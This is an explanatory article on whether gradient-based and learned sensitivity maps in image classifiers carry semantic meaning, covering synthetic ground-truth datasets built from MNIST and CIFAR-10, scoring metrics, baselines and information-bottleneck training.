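# Do learned per-pixel sensitivity maps in neural classifiers carry semantic meaning? Tests with synthetic images built from MNIST and CIFAR-10

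## What a per-pixel sensitivity map is, and what "semantic" could mean

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "7". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings (the weights) are learned from labelled images. The network computes a score for each label and returns the one with the highest score. The label doesn't show which parts of the image influenced it, so researchers use a sensitivity map, an array whose value at each pixel measures how strongly the classifier's output depends on that pixel.

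Such an array, shown as a heat map over a photograph, often has bright patches on an animal's face and very little on the grass behind it, so the network seems to have found the meaningful part of the picture. This impression is stronger for networks that compute such a map themselves and use it to predict the label. Whether the impression is right depends partly on experiments and partly on what "meaningful", or "semantic", should mean for an array of numbers.

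### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Many of the experiments use images from two small public datasets. The first, MNIST, contains 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, 784 in all, with a label from 0 to 9. Census Bureau employees wrote half the digits and high-school students wrote the other half, according to *The MNIST Database* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges. Each digit fits in a box of 20 by 20 pixels, and its centre of mass is at the centre of the image. The outer rim is therefore mostly blank, and a map that simply has higher values near the middle will overlap with the digit whatever the network has learned. The digits are now easy to classify. *The MNIST Database* lists test error rates of 12% for a plain linear classifier and 0.23% for a 2012 committee of 35 convolutional networks (networks that slide small filters across the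 image).

CIFAR-10 is harder and more varied. It has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The images come from a much larger web collection called Tiny Images. According to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page, Tiny Images was retracted because of concerns about sensitive content, but researchers still use CIFAR-10.

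Neither MNIST nor CIFAR-10 records which pixels matter. In the binary files that Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each image is stored as one byte for the label followed by 3,072 bytes of colour values (three for each of 1,024 pixels), and nothing marks where the labelled object is.

### Gradient maps

The simplest sensitivity map shows the derivative of a trained classifier's class score with respect to each pixel of an image, which is how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defined such derivatives of the class probability as explanations for single data points, whereas older feature-selection methods give one ranking for a whole dataset.

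Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. Their reasoning starts from a linear classifier, whose score for class $c$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written out as a list of pixel values. Here the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights equal to the derivative at that point:

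$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The gradient map takes the absolute value of each entry and, for colour images, keeps the largest of the three values at each pixel: $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$, where $k$ runs over red, green and blue. A single backward pass through the network yields the whole array.

The chief weakness of a sensitivity map is that its derivatives describe only the effect of tiny changes. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that an important feature can saturate the score, so that removing the feature would change the score a great deal but altering it slightly changes almost nothing. They also altered an image gradually, by so little in total that the first and last versions looked identical to a person. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives at a single pixel varied widely.

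A gradient map belongs to one image. The dataset-wide version averages the squared derivative over many images, and squaring keeps positive and negative values from cancelling. Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014), in *Principal Sensitivity Analysis*, write it as

$$s_i = \int \left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 q(x)\,dx$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output for a class, $x_i$ is pixel $i$, and $q$ is the distribution of images. In practice $q$ is simply the test set. They tried this expected squared derivative on a network that misread 1.37% of MNIST digits. The outer rims got low values, as one would hope, but the authors warned against reading much more into the result. Handwritten digits vary in position and slant, so a given pixel holds ink in one image and background in the next, and its average mixes the two. On artificial digits, noisy copies of ten fixed templates,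 the same kind of map was easier to read and gave low values to the empty regions inside the digits too.

### Learned maps

Researchers compute a gradient map after training, and doing so doesn't change the labels the classifier returns. A learned map is instead produced by a trained component of the model, usually anew for each image, and it filters what the rest of the model receives.

A gate is a number, typically between 0 and 1, that multiplies a signal. *CBAM* (Woo, Park and colleagues, 2018) introduces a small module that computes a spatial map from a middle layer's grid of values, then multiplies the grid by that map.

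An on/off mask keeps or removes each pixel instead of scaling it. In *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler, 2019), a network computes a probability $\rho_{x,y}$ for each pixel. The pixel is kept unchanged with that probability and otherwise replaced by zero. The learned map is the array of these probabilities. The paper uses an on/off mask rather than a continuous one because a dimmed pixel still carries its information. If the mask multiplies a pixel by 0.01, a later layer can multiply it by 100. Intermediate probabilities are still hard to interpret, though. A region with $\rho = 0.1$ loses most of its pixels, but the remaining ones may be enough to recognise what was there.

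The map can also be a noise level. In *Information Dropout*, Achille and Soatto (2016) multiply each value in a layer by a random factor, $z = \varepsilon \odot f(x)$. The network computes the spread of that factor, $\alpha(x)$, from the image. The training objective is a version of the information bottleneck, which keeps information about the label and discards other information about the input. It penalizes low noise, and for one common type of layer the penalty is $-\log \alpha(x)$ plus a constant. Noise therefore stays low only at locations where the improvement in classification outweighs the penalty.

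Attention weights, finally, divide up a fixed total. Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Pay Attention*, compute a score $c_i$ for each location $i$ in a middle layer and turn the scores into weights:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(c_i)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j)}$$

The classifier then receives only the weighted sum of the local descriptions, $\sum_i a_i \ell_i$. The weights always add up to 1, even for an image with nothing relevant in it, so one location's weight can rise only if others fall. A high attention weight therefore means only that a location is weighted more than others in the same image.

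Of these four, only the on/off mask of Zhmoginov and colleagues acts directly on pixels. The others act on middle layers, where each location summarises a patch of the image and the grid is usually coarser than the image. For images of 96 by 96 pixels, Achille and Soatto show maps that are 48, 24 and 12 locations on a side. If such a map is called "per-pixel", someone has enlarged it to the size of the image.

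### Two pixels, conflicting rankings

It would be convenient if a learned map and a gradient map were two routes to the same ranking of pixels. A toy classifier is enough to show that they are not. Let an image have two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let the score be

$$S = w_1 g_1 x_1 + w_2 g_2 x_2$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are learned gates and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are ordinary weights further along. The derivative of the score with respect to pixel $j$ is $w_j g_j$. Consider two models, A and B, with these settings:

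| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate in model A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Weight in model A | 1 | 10 |
| Gate in model B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Weight in model B | 3 | 2.5 |
| Derivative of the score, both models | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Contribution to the score when $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0.1$, both models | 0.9 | 0.2 |

In model A, the gate puts pixel 1 first and the derivative puts pixel 2 first. Model B computes the same score as model A for every possible image, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell them apart, but its gates rank the pixels in the opposite order. The gate values reflect how training happened to split a product into two factors. Smilkov and colleagues note that in a linear system it makes sense to treat weight times input as a pixel's contribution to the score. For this image, the contributions in the last row put pixel 1 first, although the derivatives put pixel 2 first.

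On/off masks and noise levels partly avoid this problem. Later weights cannot restore a pixel that the mask has set to zero, and a larger weight amplifies the noise along with the signal. But a pixel that passes through without masking or noise may still have little influence if the later weights applied to it are small.

There is one more wrinkle when the gates depend on the image, as they do in most of the models above. The derivative then has a second term:

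$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j} = w_j g_j + \sum_k w_k x_k \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_j}$$

A pixel whose gate is shut can still change the score by opening or closing the gates of other pixels. A low value in a learned map is therefore weak evidence that the pixel has no effect on the score.

### Four claims inside "semantic"

These conflicts arise because "important" can mean two things: data relevance, which is whether a pixel carries information about the label in the dataset, and model use, which is whether the trained network's output depends on that pixel. If two pixels always have the same value, they are equally relevant in the data, but a network can ignore one of them without losing information.

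Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, made the same distinction for Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the input features. They argued that neither aim is right in general, and a different one worked better in each of their two cases, credit-risk modelling and biological discovery. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for tabular data that uses only the data and the predictions, so it can aim only at being true to the data. The two aims can lead to different explanations even when the model is accurate, because a network with 100% accuracy on a designed dataset may have learned some association other than the one the designer intended (*AttributionLab*, 2023).

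To say that a sensitivity map "carries semantic meaning" can then amount to any of four claims:

1. The map marks the pixels that determine the label.
2. The map matches what this particular network uses.
3. The map changes with context.
4. The map matches objects that people recognise.

Each needs its own test. To check whether a map marks the pixels that determine the label, one needs to know those pixels in advance and compare them with the map. This comparison does not involve the network's behaviour. To check whether the map marks the pixels the model uses, one has to alter pixels and record how the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classes all gradient-based methods as associational and calls treating them as measures of what an intervention would do a major source of misinterpretation.

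Context dependence means that the value at a pixel changes in the way the task requires when only the rest of the image changes. If the task is to read the smaller of two digits, for example, the pixels of a 3 should get high values beside a larger 8 and low values beside a smaller 8. The expected squared derivative cannot meet this criterion because it has one value per pixel for the whole dataset. Derivatives for individual images can change with context and still fail. In the *SmoothGrad* experiment, they changed a good deal in response to differences that were invisible to people and that no task required them to reflect.

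If "semantic" means matching recognisable objects, the map is compared with an outline that a person draws, and a correct map can fail this test completely. Zhmoginov and colleagues took MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and, with probability one half, added a rectangle at a random position. The classifier had to tell altered images from untouched ones. On altered images, the learned masks hid nearly everything except the area around the rectangle, with a closer fit on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The map therefore marks, at least roughly, the pixels that determine the label. It fails the comparison because it hides the digit or frog that a person would name, and it should fail, since the label does not depend on that object.

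The reverse can presumably happen too. Jetley and colleagues remark that one version of their attention weights may learn a general concept of "objectness". Such a map would consistently highlight the object in photographs, even in tasks where the label depends on something else.

### What a good-looking map on a photograph leaves open

The early papers were fairly careful about this. Simonyan and colleagues wrote only that one can expect high-gradient pixels to correspond to the object's location. They tested this by using the map to start a colour-based segmentation and drawing a box around the result. On a large photograph benchmark in 2013, this method located objects with an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which was trained for localisation. The result is evidence about how well the map matches objects, though the colour segmentation accounts for some of the accuracy.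 They added it because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. The test did not measure whether those pixels determine the label.

A single attractive heat map is much weaker evidence. Suppose the map for an aeroplane is bright on the fuselage and dark on the sky. We can't judge data relevance from it, because we don't know how much of the dataset's label information lies in the sky. We can't establish model use without changing pixels, and with only one image we can't compare contexts. Even the match with the object may come partly from the image itself. Some methods multiply the map by the image before display, and Smilkov and colleagues warn that a sharp edge in the photograph can then appear in the result when the underlying map has no edge there.

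Readers also interpret these maps generously. Jetley and colleagues show attention maps from three depths of one network for a photograph of a climber. The lowest map appears to highlight the rocky mountain, the middle one the harness and equipment, and the highest the central object. Each map has a sensible interpretation, but it is hard to think of a map of that photograph that would lack one.

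Later work has not made inspection by eye more conclusive. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) slightly changed single pixels of CIFAR-10 images and recorded the response at successive stages of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network that they trained to 84.9% test accuracy. They found the patterns interesting but acknowledged that they could draw few firm conclusions from them. Smilkov and colleagues (2017), who judged their own maps by eye, had already identified the underlying problem that photographs come with no ground truth to score a map against. Images assembled from known parts can have a ground truth, because the person who builds them chooses which pixels decide the label.

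## How synthetic images supply a known answer

Suppose someone takes a CIFAR-10 picture, paints a small square at a random place on it, chooses red or blue by tossing a coin, and lets the colour be the label. The square is the planted feature, the part of the image that decides the label. The pixels it covers form the relevance mask, written $R$ here. The frog or truck underneath is a distractor, since it is conspicuous but has no bearing on the label. If $x_R$ stands for the pixel values inside the mask, the label is

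$$y = h(x_R)$$

where $h$ is a rule that the designer picks, in this case "red or blue?". The square moves from picture to picture, so the designer saves one mask with each image and later compares it with the classifier's sensitivity map.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses the same design, with geometric shapes laid over crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes don't help predict the shape, so marking them as important is an error, whereas the background in a photograph of a bird may help identify the bird.

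### Four conditions on the region

The mask can serve as the known answer only if four conditions hold, each of which is easy to violate by accident: its pixels are enough to determine the label, nothing outside it predicts the label, it contains no redundant copies of the evidence, and its position does not reveal the class.

Sufficiency fails when the mask leaves out part of the evidence. For example, an image might show two MNIST digits side by side, with a label for whether their sum is even and a mask that marks only the left digit. If the right digit is equally likely to be odd or even, the left one alone carries no information about the label, and a map that correctly marks both digits loses points for marking the right one. Marking both digits in the mask solves the problem here, but some tasks need a mask that marks the whole image. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*,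 Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) generated pictures labeled by whether the number of triangles is odd or even. The blank background is evidence too, because one more triangle there would flip the label. In a companion set, each picture contains exactly two of three shapes, and the classifier has to name the missing one.

Blending can also break sufficiency. If the designer slightly brightens a block of a photograph instead of painting over it, the block alone doesn't show whether it is bright because of the change or because it contains sky. The surrounding pixels help to distinguish the two cases, although they carry no information about the label on their own. These are called suppressor pixels, and it isn't an error for a network to use them.

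Information about the label can also leak outside the mask. If the designer adds a white or grey square to MNIST digits and then shifts every image to the same average brightness, a white square leaves all the other pixels slightly darker than a grey one does, so the background weakly predicts the label. Published datasets have had larger leaks. In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues built a dog-or-bird dataset in which the background matched the label perfectly, and expected a correct map to mark only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained on that dataset could reach high accuracy from either the background or the animal alone.

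Redundancy inside the mask can make a faithful map look incomplete. If the designer pastes the same MNIST digit twice on a blank canvas, a network can use only the left copy, and a map that faithfully reflects this covers only half the mask. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) uses images with this kind of redundancy. An image is positive if it contains at least one cross, and the mask includes every pixel of every cross. Half of the images chosen for scoring contain six crosses. Almost every planted feature is also redundant at the level of pixels, since any single pixel of a red square shows that the square is red, and most of a 7 is enough to recognise it. So the condition can hold for whole features but rarely for single pixels, and the scoring has to allow for that.

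A digit's position reveals its class if, for example, a canvas with room for two digits holds only one, the label is whether that digit is below five, and the designer always puts low digits on the left and high digits on the right. A network can then solve the task by checking which half contains ink. Its map may highlight the digit perfectly even though the network never uses the digit's shape. The empty half also reveals the class, because a blank left half means the digit is high. Zhou and colleagues discuss the same problem with watermarks at the top or bottom edge of a picture. They conclude that the mask must cover every place where any class's feature could have appeared, because otherwise a correct map would count as an error. Learned masks also risk label leakage, where the mask's own shape or position reveals the class to the classifier.

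### From the data to the network

The four conditions establish data relevance, but not that a trained network uses the planted feature. To ensure that it does, Zhou and colleagues take images of two classes and reassign the labels at random, so that nothing in the original images predicts them. They then add an artifact, such as a watermark, to the images with positive labels. A classifier that ignores the artifact has an expected accuracy of 50%. (If each label is instead kept with probability $r$ and flipped otherwise, that accuracy is at most the larger of $r$ and $1-r$.) With 50% expected accuracy, the chance of getting at least 95% of 200 test images right is below one in $10^{43}$. High accuracy therefore shows that the network uses something inside the mask.

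High accuracy doesn't show which pixels inside the mask the network uses. It also doesn't quite show that the network ignores everything outside, since a faint dependence on the background that never changes a decision doesn't lower accuracy. *XAI-Units* (2025) trusts answer keys derived from synthetic data only when the model is handcrafted too, because many different models can fit the same data equally well. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a package that applies the same design to time series, is less strict. It mentions the related criticism that a synthetic key may not match the decision boundary the model has learned, but treats this as a risk to consider when designing the test. The milder view seems right for whole regions, since random labels leave an accurate network no other source of information, but the stricter view is hard to avoid for individual pixels within a region.

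### Scoring a map against the mask

Let $s_i \ge 0$ be the map's value at pixel $i$. The share of map mass inside the mask is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in R} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) calls this relevance mass accuracy. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. Intersection over union (IoU) is $|B \cap R| / |B \cup R|$, where $B$ is the set of pixels above a chosen threshold.

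For example, the four relevant pixels in a 4 by 4 map might have the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, while one irrelevant pixel has 0.75 and the other eleven have 0.1.

- **Share of mass.** The relevant pixels sum to 2.6 and the irrelevant ones to 0.75 + 1.1 = 1.85, so the share is 2.6 / 4.45 = 0.58. The mask covers 0.25 of the area.
- **AUC.** There are 4 × 12 = 48 pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant pixel. The relevant pixel has the lower value in only two of them, where 0.7 and 0.2 meet the stray 0.75. The AUC is 46 / 48 = 0.96.
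- **IoU at threshold 0.5.** Four pixels exceed the threshold, three of them relevant. Together with the relevant pixel at 0.2 they make a union of five, so the IoU is 3 / 5 = 0.60.

The scores disagree because they depend on different properties of the map. AUC depends only on the order of the values, and the order here is nearly perfect. The share of mass depends on their size, so the eleven faint pixels matter: together they hold a quarter of the total. IoU depends only on which side of the threshold each value falls. Small changes to the map separate the three:

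| Map | Share of mass in $R$ | AUC | IoU at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map above | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| The same map with every value squared | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| The same map with the eleven faint pixels at 0 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| One relevant pixel at 1, all others at 0 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

Image size also matters. If the same five high or stray pixels are in an MNIST-sized image of 784 pixels and the other 779 have the value 0.1, the share of mass drops to 0.03, the AUC rises above 0.999, and the IoU stays at 0.60. An AUC close to 1 is therefore unremarkable when the planted feature is small, and the share of mass is hard to interpret without the area share, which is 0.005 here.

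Because of redundancy, a classifier may rely on only part of an object, but IoU gives higher scores to maps that cover all of it. Arras and colleagues therefore use the share of mass and a rank score instead. The rank score is the fraction of the $K$ highest pixels that lie inside the mask, where $K$ is the size of the mask (0.75 for the map above). The share of mass has the opposite weakness to IoU, since a map with a single bright pixel inside the mask gets a perfect score, as the last row of the table shows. The "pointing game" is even weaker in this respect because it only checks whether the highest pixel lies inside the mask. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call it "extremely loose".

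The choice of score can reverse a ranking of methods. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) tested six methods on black-and-white silhouettes of cartoon birds. LIME covers segments of an image and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. It scored highest on a variant of the AUC (0.93) but lowest on a similarity score that compares the whole distribution of values with the key (0.29). Integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a path from a blank image to the actual one, scored lowest on the AUC variant (0.51) and highest on similarity (0.38). Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute LIME's results to its segments, which separate the bird from the background well, and its values, which don't divide the importance correctly among the bird's parts. The gap in similarity is small compared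 with the variation between images, so only the AUC difference is clear.

Before scoring, Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of merging the three colour values at each pixel, and they reported the best one for each method and score. This favours the methods, because someone explaining a real photograph has no known answer to help them choose the best way.

### What a map has to beat

A score of 0.58 or an AUC of 0.96 is hard to judge without the same metric for a map that contains no information about the task.

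The simplest baseline is a uniform map, which has an AUC of 0.5 and a share of mass inside the mask equal to the mask's share of the image area. Zhou and colleagues plotted their results against this baseline in 2021. They trained 100 networks on randomly relabelled bird photographs with an added artifact, and 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, nearly all the mass should have been inside the mask. Of the five methods tested, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had the highest average share inside the mask, at 69%. The masks covered 40% of the image on average, so a uniform map would have reached 40%.

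A harder baseline to beat is the average of the maps over all images. It contains nothing specific to the image being tested, but it reflects where planted features tend to be. This is a large advantage on plain MNIST. If the digit lies inside the central square of 20 by 20 pixels, a map that is constant on that square and zero elsewhere puts nearly twice as much of its mass on the digit as a uniform map does. Arras and colleagues mention the same effect in photographs, where a baseline that always points to the centre does well at the pointing game. Random placement removes most of this advantage, and reporting the average map's score shows how much is left.

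Edge detectors respond to sharp changes in brightness and don't use a classifier. The strokes of an MNIST digit are only a few pixels wide, so an edge map covers much of the digit. A square painted on a CIFAR-10 picture also has sharp edges. An edge detector will therefore score well unless the distractors have edges just as strong. This is a realistic worry because Tjoa and Guan found that many of the methods they tested highlighted only the edges of objects.

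The remaining baseline is the map of an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing, so any structure in its map comes from the image and the architecture. To show an effect of learning, a trained network's map must score clearly higher. For at least one popular method, Grad-CAM, Tjoa and Guan cite earlier work in which maps from trained and randomised networks looked much alike.

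Eckstein and colleagues used a generative network to turn an MNIST digit into a similar-looking digit of another class. They then copied the pixels that a map marked into the altered image from the original, and scored the map by how far the classifier returned to its original answer and how few pixels this took. A random map scored 0.46 and Grad-CAM 0.52. The best method scored 0.84, but so did the plain pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images, a baseline that requires no access to the classifier's inner workings. A high score on MNIST was therefore no evidence that a map had extracted anything from the network. On a harder set of electron-microscope images, the plain difference scored 0.63 and the best method 0.79.

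### How published generators define the answer

Most generators use a key with two values, relevant and irrelevant. CLEVR-XAI, a dataset by Arras and colleagues, also pairs each image with a question. The images are computer-rendered scenes of three to ten solid shapes on a plain grey surface. For a simple question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, the key marks only that object. A second, looser key marks all objects, to check that the map at least avoids the background. For questions about counting or comparing, Arras and colleagues found no unique way to define the relevant objects, so they supply four keys, ranging from the objects that the question singles out to every object in the scene.

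Tjoa and Guan's program draws images in ten classes, nine of which contain a simple "cell". Three classes have round cells, with or without a bar or plus sign inside, three have rectangular cells that differ in colour, and three have round cells with one, three or eight tails. The program builds an answer key along with each picture. It assigns 0 to the background, 0.4 to pixels that only show where the cell is (localisation), and 0.9 to pixels that tell the classes apart (discriminating features), such as the bar or the coloured border. The two nonzero levels correspond to different claims about meaning, since the 0.9 pixels determine the label while the 0.4 pixels complete the object that a person would recognise.

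The scoring mixes the two claims again. A pixel counts as a hit only if the map assigns it to the correct level, so a map that marks the border and leaves the body blank misses every pixel of the body. Tjoa and Guan tested eight methods on three standard networks with average accuracies between 95% and 99%. Recall, the fraction of relevant pixels found, was generally low, which they attributed to grainy maps and to most methods leaving the inside of the cells unmarked. The graininess is a fair complaint, but the unmarked insides are less clearly an error, since the inside of a cell often does nothing to distinguish it from other cells. Images without a cell lower the averages further, because the key for these images is zero everywhere and the published formulas then give every map a precision and recall of zero. Tjoa and Guan concede that the key depends on human judgement and may have no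 unique definition.

A key can also hold exact attribution values, so that a map has to get the amounts right as well as the places. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, compute the label as a weighted sum over patterns:

$$F(I) = \sum_i w_i \, g(p_i, I)$$

Here $g(p_i, I)$ is the number of times pattern $p_i$ occurs in image $I$, scaled where necessary to lie between 0 and 1. The weight $w_i$ is the key's value for the pixels of that pattern. One dataset, AIXI-Shape, contains circles, squares and crosses, with at most two of each and no overlap. The other, AIXI-Color, contains circles in three intensities. Both have 50,000 training images of 128 by 128 pixels. The weights for the three patterns are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18.

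The key's values are exact at the level of patterns under this linear rule, but not under some of the paper's other rules. One version passes each count through a sine. If the count is divided by its maximum of two, the first circle adds 0.39 to the output and the second only 0.16, although both have the same value in the key. The classification rule returns 1 when $g_1 - 0.5\,g_2 \ge 0$. With at most two objects of each kind, this condition fails only when the image has none of the first pattern and at least one of the second. An image with one circle and one square therefore keeps its label when the square is removed, yet the square has half the circle's weight in the key.

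Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2023) checked the key against LIME, run on every combination of covered and uncovered objects. They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, which is 0 for identical maps and 1 at worst. For AIXI-Shape and the sine rule, the distance was 0.06 when LIME explained the rule itself and 0.07 when it explained a network trained on the rule, compared with 0.87 for LIME with the fewest samples. The agreement is close, but the check is partly circular because it relies on LIME, which is itself one of the explanation methods such a key is meant to judge. They also argue that a network which reproduces the rule accurately must have learned the rule's weights. This holds for whole objects under the linear rule, since the dataset includes images with an object missing and the network must predict those correctly too. The argument doesn't extend to pixels within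 an object, because a network may need only part of an outline to recognise a circle.

The most recent approach takes the key from the trained network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2026) build on FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of cartoon birds assembled from parts such as beak, wings and tail. The importance of part $S_j$ is the change in the network's output when the part disappears:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

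Some training images lack one or more parts, so incomplete birds are familiar inputs. The key now directly measures how much the model uses each part, and it remains valid for a network that makes mistakes. It is still coarse, since every pixel of a part gets the same value. Redundancy also remains a problem. Zhou and colleagues explain that when a test removes one feature at a time and either of two features is enough, removing the first changes nothing. For an image with six crosses and the label "at least one cross", the formula would give each cross an importance of about zero, even though the label depends only on the crosses.

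## Maps trained to pass little information: added patches and distractor digits

When a red or blue square on a picture of a frog determines the label, ordinary training doesn't penalize the classifier for also using the frog, as long as the answers are correct. Several research groups have therefore changed the training loss so that every bit of information the model takes from the image increases it. The accurate solution with the lowest loss then ignores the frog, and the places that still let information through form a learned map.

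### Mutual information and the bottleneck

Information here means a reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty of a random quantity $Y$ is its entropy, measured in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A label that depends on a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten equally likely digits have $\log_2 10 = 3.3$ bits. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other, a reading that *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) also gives:

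$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent. In the example, the square's colour and the label share 1 bit of information, while the frog and the label share none.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek built the information bottleneck on this quantity in 1999. The model first turns the image $x$ into an intermediate description $z$ and then predicts the label $y$ from $z$ alone. In the form that Achille and Soatto use, training minimizes

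$$\mathcal{L} = H(y|z) + \beta\, I(x;z)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once $z$ is known. The second is the information $z$ retains about the image, and the positive number $\beta$ is the penalty per bit.

Suppose the picture is a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels and the square is 5 pixels wide. The square has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions, so its position takes 9.6 bits to specify, and its colour adds 1 bit. The whole picture takes roughly 10,000 bits.

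| What $z$ contains | Label uncertainty left | Information about the image | Loss at $\beta = 0.05$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The colour alone | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| The square's pixels, in place | 0 | 10.6 | 0.53 | 2.12 |
| The whole picture | 0 | 10,000 | 500 | 2,000 |

The best description is the colour alone, but a map over pixels cannot show the square's colour without also showing its position, which makes up most of the information passed. Showing the square still gives the lower loss at $\beta = 0.05$, but an empty map does at $\beta = 0.2$, and the crossover lies at about 0.09. The right $\beta$ therefore depends on how many bits the planted feature takes to describe, which nobody knows for a real photograph.

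Mutual information also doesn't measure how many pixels a mask shows. If a mask shows only the top left pixel of the square and hides the other 24, that pixel still carries the full 10.6 bits, because the square's size is fixed. The objective therefore scores the corner and the whole square equally. If the size also varies, showing only the corner passes less information than showing the whole square. A mask that neatly covers a planted feature therefore does more than the bottleneck requires, and the neatness must have another source, such as the smoothness of the network that draws the mask.

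Neither term of the loss can be computed exactly for real images, because that would require the probability of every possible image. The methods below minimize upper bounds instead.

### A noise level for every activation

Information Dropout gives each value in a layer (an activation) its own learned noise level $\alpha(x)$. To price the information that survives the noise, Achille and Soatto use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Over $N$ training images the loss is

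$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y_i|z)\right] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p(z|x_i)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The second compares the distribution of $z$ for this image with its distribution over all images. If the two are the same, $z$ contains no information about the input image. Since the overall distribution is unknown, Achille and Soatto substitute a simple distribution chosen to resemble the activations that such networks produce.

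For log-normal noise, where the logarithm of the random factor on each activation follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\alpha$, and for activations that are either zero or positive, the loss for one image becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y|z)\right] - \beta \sum_j \log \alpha_j(x) + \text{const.}$$

with $j$ running over the activations. (The published formula has both signs reversed, evidently a slip, because the accompanying text calls the second term a penalty on low noise.) Halving the noise on one activation costs $\beta \log 2$, the price of exactly one bit. The map shows the total KL divergence at each location of a layer, which is high where the noise is low.

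Achille and Soatto found that very large noise led to poor results on new images, so they kept $\alpha$ below 0.7. At that limit, the random factor lies between one half and two about two thirds of the time. Even at the noisiest location, an activation is therefore distorted but not erased, and since each location has dozens of activations with separate noise, later layers can average some of the noise away. A dark area in this kind of map marks a location that passes on less information, but still some.

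Achille and Soatto tried the method on Cluttered MNIST, an existing dataset of 96 by 96 pixel images that each contain one digit and 21 distractors, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. With a small $\beta$, information about both the digit and the distractors reached the upper layers. With a larger $\beta$, the distractors faded from the maps, and the remaining information was enough to locate the digit. According to Achille and Soatto, the distractors are dropped at the first layer whose receptive field, the area of the image that affects one location in the map, is large enough to show that they are irrelevant. The layers listed in the paper imply receptive fields of about 7, 19 and 43 pixels on a side for the three maps shown. An MNIST digit is up to 20 pixels tall, so the receptive field of a location in the first map covers only a piece of stroke, which is too little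 to determine whether the stroke belongs to the digit.

Achille and Soatto offer only visual evidence for these maps, from three images. They do not measure how well the maps match the digit's known position, although they could have done so with this dataset.

Their other synthetic dataset reverses the roles of the two image collections. They covered part of each CIFAR-10 picture with an MNIST digit and trained a network to name the CIFAR-10 class, which makes the digit a distractor. Then they trained a second network to read the digit from the first network's noisy intermediate description. As $\beta$ rose, the second network made more errors on the digit, while the first made fewer on the CIFAR-10 class, which Achille and Soatto attribute to less overfitting (fitting accidents of the training images). These results, reported as curves, are good evidence that the bottleneck removes information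 about a conspicuous but irrelevant object. They don't show that the noise map is dark where the digit is, because the second network tests the description as a whole. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, with a network reduced to a quarter of its filters, raising $\beta$ first lowered the test error, then increased it steeply once too little information about the label got through.

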